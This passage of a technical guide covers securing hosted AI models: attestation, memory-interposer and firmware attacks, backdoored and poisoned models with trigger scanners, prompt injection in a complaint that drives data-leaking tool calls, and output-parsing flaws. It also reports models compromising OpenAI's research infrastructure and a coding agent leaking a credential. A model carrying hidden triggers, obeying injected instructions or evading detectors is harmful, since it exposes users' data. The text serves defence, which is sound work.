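Suppose the firm with the complaint records moves its model to a confidential virtual machine. For each new session, its client program would do the following:

1. The client sends the guest a new random number.
2. The guest creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It requests a report from the processor that includes the launch measurement, the random number and the public key. It also collects a report from the GPU.
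3. The client checks both reports and stops if any check fails.
4. The client uses the public key to set up an encrypted session and sends the complaint.
5. The guest decrypts the complaint, the model summarises it, and the guest encrypts the summary for the return journey.

The third step needs several checks. The client must confirm that:

- both signatures lead to the chip makers, which have not revoked the keys
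- the random number is the one it just sent, so that the host cannot reuse an old report
- the measurement matches software that the firm, or someone it trusts, has inspected
- debug mode is off, and the firmware includes the latest security fixes
- the GPU is in confidential mode and belongs to the same machine as the processor
- the session uses the public key in the report

Even careful checks may not show a client which machine it is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual encryption for web traffic. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None stopped a relay attack, in which the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one.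 The problem affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

The firm should therefore also check the identity of the particular machine and accept only machines it knows are in its provider's data centres.

### What Microsoft, Google and Apple offer

Microsoft and Google rent out confidential virtual machines with GPUs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses similar ideas for Apple's own AI features, but customers can't rent it to host a model.

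| Offering | Protection | Who runs the model | Who checks the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure confidential virtual machines with GPUs | AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | The customer | The customer, or a service it chooses |
| Google Cloud confidential virtual machines with GPUs | Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | The customer | The customer, or a service it chooses |
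| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips and a locked-down operating system | Apple | The user's device, against a public log of approved software |

Apple's approach is easier for users, because their devices check the servers automatically and outside researchers can inspect the published software. But Apple makes the chip, the server software and the device that checks them, so the user depends heavily on one company. On Azure or Google Cloud, the chip makers are separate from the provider, but the customer has to build or choose the checking software. Both clouds began with one GPU per confidential machine, so a customer whose model is too large for one GPU would need to confirm multi-GPU support before planning around either.

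The slowdown depends on the hardware, the software and what the researchers measured. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100s in confidential mode had 4% to 8% lower throughput, with a smaller penalty for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested the hardware combination Google offers, found that users waited about 21% longer with a small model and 27% to 30% longer with a larger one.

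Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, tested NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs with Intel TDX. Well-configured systems lost only 1% to 3% of their throughput, but systems running standard software could lose 30% to 40%. The main cause of the slowdown on a single GPU was the encrypted channel for commands, which added about 12 microseconds to each command. One test sent 181 commands per decode step, adding at least 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 2.6. When the researchers bundled the commands, the penalty for the step fell from 141% to 4%.

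A buyer should therefore test its own model and engine before rejecting confidential computing as too slow. It should also time a restart, since Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation and machine startup take.

### Attacks with access to the hardware

Researchers broke these protections repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. In several attacks, they placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module.

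*Battering RAM* (2025) used an interposer that cost about $50 and worked on older DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device redirected protected memory addresses, which let an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an older copy. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, suggested that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get the access needed, and said the attack would leave no trace.

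*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that newer DDR5 servers were also vulnerable. The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for this kind of attack. They exploited a weakness in server processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. They recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine by watching for repeated patterns.

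With that key, they could sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need access to the provider's data centre, because the key could come from any suitable server the attacker owns. This is the main reason for a client to check the identity of the particular machine as well as the signature.

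Server processors can verify that memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest value. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited this with an interposer built from $159 of parts. It silently discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers could read a victim's memory and make a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News reports in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) that they demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode. The optional stronger mode did not stop the false attestation.

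AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from what their products promise to prevent. AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that an attack requiring physical access "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", though AMD released extra protections against that attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that AMD planned no firmware updates for TEE.fail and that Intel could not fix its memory encryption with a microcode update.

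The chip makers' position is reasonable for a large provider that guards its buildings and keeps careful records of who enters them. A small GPU cloud in a rented data centre may find it harder to keep people away from the servers. In both cases the customer still depends on the provider to do this, so the position doesn't fit the claim that customers no longer need to trust the provider.

### Attacks through software

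The chip makers can't dismiss software attacks in the same way, because confidential computing is supposed to protect against a malicious host. AMD had a particularly bad year for such attacks.

StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026, affected five generations of AMD processors. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* explains that a malicious host could use it to run code inside a confidential virtual machine. CISPA, the German research centre that found it, lists demonstrated attacks on login software and encryption keys.

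In April 2026, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) described how a host could interfere with the connections inside an AMD processor during startup. The processor then reported that its protections were on, even though a crucial part had never been set up. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD released fixes, but a similar attack, *Mior* (2026), used a different route through the same connections.

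Another attack undermines the advice to check firmware versions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, the EPYC 7003 series, known as Milan. An attacker who runs code on outdated firmware can extract the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. With that secret, a machine could apparently sign a report that lists newer firmware than it is running. Customers that rely on attestation should avoid Milan.

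| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What researchers obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a $50 interposer | Corruption and replay of encrypted memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Outside the makers' threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, control of the host and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD guest | None for the memory encryption |
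| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host | Code execution inside an AMD guest | Microcode update |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware | Full access to an AMD guest's memory; false attestation | Firmware update |
| Milan key extraction (May 2026) | Control of the host's software and outdated firmware | The secret behind the attestation keys | Avoid these processors |
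| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access, control of the host and $159 of parts | Access to an Intel guest's memory; false attestation | Outside the makers' threat model |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware | Full access to an AMD guest's memory; false attestation | Firmware for server makers due in December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Parts of an AMD guest's private state | Microcode; firmware for server makers due in November |

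The access an attack requires matters more than the number of attacks. *SKYFALL* needs only privileged software on the host, so an intruder who had escaped from another tenant's virtual machine might be able to use it. Mior and Fabricked also require control of the start-up firmware, which a dishonest provider is more likely to have than an intruder. Customers should ask their provider which firmware each server runs, because a fix published by AMD reaches them only after the server maker prepares the update and the provider restarts the machine.

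Confidential computing still helps against escapes. In the PwnEscape attack, a guest read pieces of its host's memory. If the neighbouring tenants had used confidential virtual machines, most of their data in that memory would have been encrypted, and the attacker would have needed another flaw to read it.

### What attestation doesn't show

Attestation identifies the software that a machine started with, but it doesn't show whether that software is safe. A version of vLLM with a serious flaw still produces a valid report, because the fingerprint in the report only identifies the program. If an attacker takes over the engine later, the launch measurement stays the same.

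The client also needs to know what the measurement covers. An image may load its weights, settings or Python code after it starts. If it doesn't check their hashes, someone could replace them without changing the report. The safest image contains a full list of hashes and accepts only files that match it, so making the image accept a changed file would also change the measurement.

A confidential virtual machine would make it harder for the cloud provider's staff to read the complaint-records firm's data. It would not protect the data from the stranger's loading code, which runs inside the protected memory and can read every complaint in plain text. The firm would still need its code review and its block on outbound traffic.

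### What the host can no longer inspect

The encryption that protects an honest customer also protects a malicious workload. The provider can't scan a confidential guest's memory for malware, watch what its programs do or take a readable copy of its memory after an attack. The provider can still see when the guest runs, how much traffic it sends and where that traffic goes, and can block its connections or shut it down. The hypervisor also still restricts the guest's access to other tenants.

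Abuse detection becomes harder too. AWS can store and review Fable traffic because its software handles the prompts in readable form. If only the customer and a sealed image could read them, AWS would have to put its abuse filter inside that image. The customer could then inspect the filter before approving the image and see which prompts it would send to a reviewer.

A provider that hosts sealed workloads therefore has to do more checking before they start. It can scan the image and the model's files, then run its own attestation check to confirm that the guest started with the approved image. If a customer wants to keep even the image secret, the provider can rely only on the outer boundary and should give that machine no access to internal systems.

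## Handling outputs, which the boundary lets through

The model's answers have to leave the machine, so sealed memory, narrow credentials and blocked egress don't stop them. The harm an answer can do depends on what receives it. A wrong command in a chat window may only annoy the reader, but the same text can delete a database if a program runs it.

### A hidden trigger in a perfectly isolated machine

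Suppose a software company wants an open-weight model to help its developers write code. It accepts only safetensors files, gives the model its own virtual machine and GPU, attaches no cloud identity and blocks all egress. These controls all work perfectly, but whoever trained the model gave it a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model writes code with a security hole when the input contains the name of a common payment library.

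1. A developer asks for an account page and mentions the library.
2. The model returns code that works but doesn't properly check who is asking for a customer's records.
3. The developer tries the page, sees that it works and adds it to the company's product.
4. The company installs the new version on its web server, which can read the customer database.
5. The attacker, who knows which mistake to look for, visits the public website and downloads other people's records.

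The attacker doesn't need access to the model's machine, and that machine's logs would contain an ordinary request and answer. The theft happens on a web server that the isolation doesn't cover. Deleting the model afterwards wouldn't help much, because the insecure code would still be in the product.

### Why file scanners miss it

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files from model poisoning, in which an attacker trains a hidden behaviour into the weights. Malware scanners look for code that would run when the model is loaded, and poisoned weights contain none. The files have the same layout as a clean model's and differ only in the values of the weights, no single one of which a scanner could recognise as a backdoor.

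Runtime analysis can't detect insecure code in the model's answers either, because the engine makes the same system calls whether the code is secure or not. Hashes and signatures also don't help if the maker's own release already contained the backdoor.

### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can train a backdoor into a model and upload it, or plant poisoned text where an honest model maker will collect it for training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists several stages at which poisoned data can enter, including pretraining (the first and longest stage, which uses a huge body of text), instruction tuning and training from human feedback.

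*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Model makers once had some reason to think so, because an attacker who needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data would need an enormous amount for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise.

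A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, both here and in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller data set.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code, because it taught the model to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and which nobody would ship. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened a related backdoor. An attacker who uploads their own model doesn't face these limits, because they control all of the fine-tuning.

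Screening the data can miss poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that do little or nothing by themselves but create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German, the intended behaviour. The suggested explanation is that, without clean examples for contrast, training links the behaviour to the task as a whole. With clean examples, the model learns that the task alone doesn't call for German, so it treats the trigger as the cue. A team that tests a suspicious data set by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly clear it.

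Some backdoors are harder to plant. *Kerkoporta* (2026) concerns coding agents, which write and run code through tools. In one of its tests, the attack never worked on unfamiliar kinds of task when 10% or less of the training data was poisoned. At higher shares it often worked, but mostly when the training examples included written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Removing that reasoning cut the success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 84–95% to 1% or less. A defender can watch for such reasoning in the model's output, as long as the service shows it.

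### A backdoor that depends on the hardware

A customer who tests a coding model before using it could easily miss a backdoor triggered by the type of chip the model runs on. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor in *FloatDoor*. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. The researchers trained a model to amplify these differences into an internal signal, and to write vulnerable code when the signal matched the target chip.

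The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and checked its answers to a set of Python tasks with CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws. On the targeted NVIDIA A100, 49.0% of answers were vulnerable. On an H200, which represented the auditor's machine, 15.7% were vulnerable, not far above the 11.8% measured before the researchers added the harmful behaviour. The model's scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points.

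As a rough calculation, suppose the software company's model writes 200 pieces of security-sensitive code a year and reviewers catch 80% of the flawed ones. At the 11.8% rate, about 24 would be flawed and five would reach the product. At 49%, 98 would be flawed and about 20 would reach the product. The real numbers should be lower, because the test used tasks on which models tend to make mistakes, but the company still needs the review even with a clean model.

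In a harmless version of the attack, removing the smallest 10% of the weights or calculating at higher precision almost completely destroyed the hardware signal, with little effect on the model's abilities. But higher precision slows the model down, and Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected these measures might get around them. A simpler precaution is to run acceptance tests on the same type of GPU as production, with the same engine and settings. Customers of a managed service should ask whether the provider moves models between GPU types.

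### Code that gets worse with irrelevant wording

Some models write worse code in certain contexts even though nobody seems to have planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and paired each one with each of 121 descriptions of the customer, such as its industry or location, that should not have affected the code. They sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

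Without any added description, 19% of the answers (about 48 of 250) contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did (68 of 250). Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on which code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85, so the exact rates are uncertain. With 121 descriptions, a few differences would arise by chance, but chance doesn't explain well why they centre on topics the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

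In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every result had severe flaws. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

VentureBeat's claim that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance" goes well beyond the evidence. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow political rules may have taught it to associate these groups with bad behaviour in general. If so, a scanner that looks for planted triggers might find nothing, because there may have been no poisoned examples.

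Flawed code is the same problem for the customer whether or not anyone intended the flaws. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding model in the environment where they will use it rather than rely on public benchmarks, and Microsoft tells Foundry customers to test any model as part of their complete system. A company could run its usual coding tasks with and without its name, country and industry in the prompt, and compare the flaws in the resulting code.

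### Microsoft's scanner for backdoors

Microsoft has also looked for a way to find planted backdoors without knowing the trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects the text that the model produces under 510 different sampling settings. This text often includes poisoned training examples.
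2. It searches the text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It scores pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, reduces the variety of possible answers and moves them away from the normal ones.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

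Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. It requires the model's files, however, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an API.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence. Only six had learned to write insecure code, the behaviour in the software company's case, and it caught five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in eighteen.

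The last step also limits which backdoors the scanner can detect. It checks for fixed sentences and for a large rise in vulnerable code, so someone would have to write a new check for a backdoor that, for example, biased loan decisions. Microsoft says that open-ended behaviours such as insecure code are harder to detect, and recommends the scanner as one defence among several. Microsoft doesn't say in the announcement that it runs the scanner on the models in Foundry's catalogue, so customers should ask.

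Other researchers have found limits to the idea behind it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series, not to a fixed phrase. The researchers drew 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and short texts, so this didn't test Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on a topic leak much less than fixed phrases.

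*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding triggers, using about 800 backdoored models built for the study, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found one. Trying some 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real defender who doesn't know the phrase might not have included it.

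Their results also show why ordinary benchmarks are a poor check for backdoors. The backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 points of those of matching clean models. Scores on one benchmark, which measures truthfulness, differed by up to ten points. That difference could serve as a warning, but detecting it requires a clean version of the model, which the buyer of a suspicious model usually doesn't have.

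Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 when the attacker had prepared for the method. A clean result from any of these tools therefore justifies somewhat more confidence in a model, but not skipping the review of its code.

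### Prompt injection and the permissions behind a tool call

An honest model can also produce a harmful output because of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. The model receives the user's request and this material as one sequence of tokens. It has no reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from text it is only meant to work on, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

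The damage depends on what the customer's application lets the model do. Suppose the firm with the complaint records turns its summariser into an assistant that can look up records and send emails. Someone submits a complaint telling the model to find other people's complaints and send them to an outside address. The model responds with two correctly formatted tool calls. The firm's application carries them out under its own account, which can read every record and email anyone.

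The model's machine opened no connections and only returned text. Its lack of credentials made no difference because the firm's own database and mail server carried out the remaining steps. If the provider runs the agent for the customer, the permissions may belong to a service agent instead, but they still determine what an injected instruction can reach.

The firm should therefore put its controls in the application:

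- The lookup tool should take the customer's number from the case that is open, not from the model, so that it can't fetch anyone else's records.
- The email tool should write only to the address on file for that customer.
- A person should approve refunds, deletions and anything else that is hard to undo.

With these limits, a hostile complaint could still spoil its own summary or produce a strange email to its author, but it couldn't expose other customers.

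Filters also help. Microsoft recommends its Prompt Shields, which scan inputs for signs of an attack, and regular checks of the model's outputs. It also advises customers to keep separate data sets for applications that serve employees, customers and the public. An attacker can reword an instruction until it passes a filter, but the tool still can't read data it has no permission to access. The firm should therefore set permissions as if the filter will sometimes fail.

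The choice of model affects how often this happens. VentureBeat cites a NIST finding that DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking (prompt injection aimed at an agent). A backdoor could have the same effect without any injected text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents secretly trained to send data out through their tools, and notes that researchers have moved from odd-looking trigger words to phrases that fit naturally into a request. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would probably miss such a phrase. Narrow permissions limit the harm from both hijacking and backdoors.

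### When the inference host mishandles an output

A model's output can run as code if software on the model's own machine treats it as code. This happened in vLLM's parser for extracting tool calls from the answers of Qwen3-Coder, a coding model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) explains that when the parser didn't recognise an argument's declared type, it evaluated the model's text as Python. A user could therefore run code on the server by getting the model to write it.

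The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, but only on servers where the operator had turned on automatic tool calling and chosen this parser. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM's developers added the parser in July 2025. They disclosed the flaw on 20 August and released the fix, version 0.10.1.1, the same day.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "Important" rather than critical because an attacker needs a valid login. That rating is reasonable for a server inside one company. On a public pay-per-token service, anyone who opens an account has a valid login, so its operator should have treated the flaw as critical.

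Once the text runs as code, isolation measures such as a virtual machine, an identity with few permissions and blocked outbound traffic would limit what the attacker could reach next. But the attacker would already be on the machine that holds the weights and, in a shared service, other customers' prompts.

This is a good argument for parsing outputs outside the engine. A parser needs only the text of one answer and the list of tools the customer offered, not the weights, the GPU or anyone else's requests. The engine could return plain text to a small separate machine with no credentials, which would extract the tool calls and pass them on. A similar flaw there would expose much less, particularly if each customer had its own parser. The customer's application could also parse the text itself. In either place, the parser should read arguments in a data format such as JSON, which can be read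 without being run, and reject any that don't fit.

Moving the parser to a separate machine would also make the service more reliable. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) describes another vLLM tool parser whose search pattern was so complicated that certain text could severely slow the service or make it unavailable. If the parser ran separately, such text would slow or block the parser while the engine kept serving other customers.

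Separate parsing would leave some of the risk in the engine. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48944* (2025) describes a flaw in vLLM that let one malformed tool definition from a customer crash the inference worker, which stayed down until someone restarted it. An engine that forces answers into a declared format has to process the definition itself, so the operator should check definitions before they reach it. Separate parsing also adds a network step and another service to maintain. That extra work is easier to justify when many customers share an engine. For a small private deployment, patching promptly may be enough.

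### A second sandbox for code the model writes

Many applications deliberately run code that the model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet or test a program. They need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can run without affecting other systems. The sandbox should be separate from the model's own virtual machine, even if that machine is very well isolated.

The machine running the engine holds valuable weights and many people's prompts, and it needs almost no network access. Code for one user's task needs that user's files and perhaps some software packages from the internet. If both run on one machine, the code might be able to read the prompts and weights, and the operator has to open network routes that the engine doesn't need. Putting the code in a separate container inside the same virtual machine only partly solves this, because the engine and the code would still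 share a kernel.

Microsoft recommends running code in a fresh, isolated environment each time and destroying that environment afterwards, so that hostile code in one task can't leave anything behind for the next. Microsoft also advises operators to limit processor time, memory and disk space, stop jobs that run too long, and log what the code does. If a task needs a credential, the application should issue one that works only for that task and expires when the task ends.

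During the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI then announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and stricter control of model weights (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

A sandbox contains code only while the code is running inside it. The account page in the software company's case would have worked normally in any sandbox, and the danger began when the company copied it to a web server with access to real data. Before that step, the company should run a security analyser such as CodeQL on everything the model writes. Someone who understands the product should also read any code that handles logins, permissions or database queries. A second model can help with the review, but it should come from a different developer, because another copy of the first could have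 the same backdoor.

### Controls and owners

| Output risk | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone relies on a false or biased answer | Tests on the customer's own tasks; human review of important decisions | The customer team that uses the answers |
| A backdoor changes the model's answers | Control of training data; a trigger scan where the weights are available; tests on production hardware | The model maker for the data; whoever admits the model for the scan and tests |
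| Insecure code reaches a product | A security analyser and human review before release | The customer's developers |
| An injected instruction causes a harmful tool call | Narrow tools, a permission check on each action and human approval for serious ones; input filters as an extra layer | The customer's application team; the provider for any filters it supplies |
| Model-written code attacks the system that runs it | A fresh sandbox for each task, with limited network access and no lasting credentials | Whoever operates the code-running tool |
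| The inference host runs or mishandles an output | Prompt patching; parsing on a separate machine without weights or credentials | Whoever operates the engine |

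## Testing whether a provider's isolation holds

A customer can run most of the output controls itself, but it rarely sees the host, the hypervisor or the network between tenants. To judge those, it has to weigh the provider's evidence and test what it can from inside its own deployment.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists evidence from weakest to strongest. Evidence ranks higher if it comes from someone other than the provider, if it is about the running system, and if the buyer can check it.

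| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing statement | Which claims to ask about | Whether any of them is true |
| Compliance certificate | That an auditor found a listed set of controls in place | Whether one tenant can reach another, or anything about products outside its scope |
| Published design | Where the provider means the boundaries to be | Whether the running machines match the design |
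| Contract term | What the provider owes the customer if it breaks a promise | Whether the promise holds today |
| Outside review | That independent specialists looked for gaps in a stated scope | Anything outside that scope, or any later change |
| Bug bounty | That outsiders may attack the live service and get paid for what they find | How many skilled people tried |
| Attestation that the customer checks | Which software this particular machine started with | Whether that software is safe |
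| Formal proof | That a property holds for every input to the parts it models | Anything about the hardware, settings and software outside the model |

The strongest evidence tends to cover the least of a provider's system. A proof about a hypervisor doesn't help if a monitoring dashboard shows one customer's logs to another. A buyer should therefore write down the exact claim it cares about, such as "no other customer's code runs on our GPU", and ask for evidence of that claim.

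Contract terms vary a lot between providers. BizTechReports (2026) describes research by the analyst firm Omdia, which found that over a third of neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) minimise their contractual liability. If a contract promises isolation but limits damages to a month's fees, the customer can recover little when the isolation fails.

Bounties are rare among these companies. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Together AI as the only neocloud its authors knew of that paid for reports of flaws. The bounty did not prevent a leak there. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that one of the company's AI coding agents put a credential in a public code repository, and an intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June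 and July 2026.

A break-in at NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference, illustrates the limit of attestation. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in the inference engine SGLang and could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. A correct launch measurement would presumably not have revealed the intrusion.

### NCC Group's review of AWS Nitro

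In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group to examine whether the design of its Nitro System keeps AWS staff away from customers' data. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, assess seven claims:

1. AWS staff have no way to log in to a host.
2. No administrative API can access customer content on a host.
3. Staff have no way to read customer content on a host's own storage or on encrypted EBS volumes, which are AWS's network disks.
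4. Staff have no way to read encrypted network traffic.
5. Every use of an administrative API requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS logs every such use.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software, which staff can't install directly.

NCC Group concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. For example, operators' access tokens expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. The third claim also requires action from the customer, because AWS still allows unencrypted EBS volumes.

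The consultants reached these conclusions by interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's documents. They ran no hands-on tests and did not examine the code in depth. The hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the buildings were out of scope. Redford and Kuan write that NCC Group can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that AWS built the system as designed.

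AWS quoted NCC Group's main finding fairly, including its opening words, "As a matter of design", but also told customers that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims", which a buyer could easily take to mean more than the review supports. The review is good evidence that AWS designed the system to exclude its own staff and that experienced outsiders found no flaw in the design. It provides almost no evidence about whether one tenant could attack another, which depends heavily on the hypervisor, and it describes the system as of early 2023.

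A buyer can ask the same questions about any outside review: who paid for it, what the reviewers left out, whether they tested a live system, and which version they saw. If the provider will share only a summary, the buyer should first ask for the pages on scope and method.

### SemiAnalysis's test of 25 AI clouds

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 live clusters from 25 providers for ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds. They looked for outdated software and wrong settings. They worked from public descriptions of known flaws, some more than three years old, and used AI models to help write harmless demonstrations. These known flaws were enough for their tests, and they discovered no new ones.

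| Cause | What the testers could reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants shared Kubernetes nodes that ran old software | Other tenants' metadata, then code execution in a second tenant that the testers owned | Separate nodes for each tenant, current software and network rules that deny by default |
| A dashboard's credential could read every tenant's data | Logs and metrics from banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency | Limits in the data store as well as on the dashboard |
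| Wrong or missing keys on InfiniBand, a fast network between GPU servers | The names of machines outside the testers' own cluster: 532 entries in one case and 80 in another | Removal of the shared default partition, and correct keys |
| An NVIDIA Container Toolkit still open to NVIDIAScape | Administrator rights on the virtual machine around the container | A fixed version of the toolkit |
| A network card with its own built-in computer, left open to the tenant | A path to the software that separates tenants' traffic | The card's zero-trust mode, and fresh firmware for each new tenant |

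The worst case combined several ordinary mistakes. The provider used vCluster, which gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane, but ran their workloads on shared machines. It also ran software that was more than two years out of date and exposed the program that manages containers on each machine to the internet. Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways into other tenants and built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon.

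One of the neighbouring tenants sold inference to the public, partly through OpenRouter. An attacker could have read its customers' prompts and perhaps altered the answers. A coding agent might then have run a hostile command from an altered answer. The customers could have been harmed even if they had never heard of the company whose machines were at fault.

vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms this account and says that its documentation advises against shared machines for this use. vCluster sells the alternative, but its distinction is correct: a separate control plane doesn't stop a container escape on a machine that two tenants share.

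At several providers, the NVIDIAScape testers reached only the virtual machine around the container, but they did not try to break out of it.

SemiAnalysis gave each provider 90 days to fix its flaws, and all of them met the deadline. Nanos and colleagues checked some of the fixes themselves and relied on the provider's written confirmation for the others. When a provider responded slowly or with hostility, SemiAnalysis told its customers and investors.

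The report doesn't give the share of the 25 providers that had a flaw crossing the tenant boundary. The examples don't reveal it either, since several may concern the same provider, and one InfiniBand finding appears to date from a test in November 2025. The providers also weren't a random sample, because they had supplied clusters for a rating. Some may have prepared their clusters carefully, but at least one blamed a missing InfiniBand key on its rush to get the machines ready.

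SemiAnalysis doesn't name any provider with a cross-tenant flaw, so a buyer can't use its report to exclude anyone. The later *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rates 77 named providers, but it leaves out pay-per-token APIs, and its ratings reflect performance, price and support as well as security. A rating alone therefore doesn't show whether a provider is secure.

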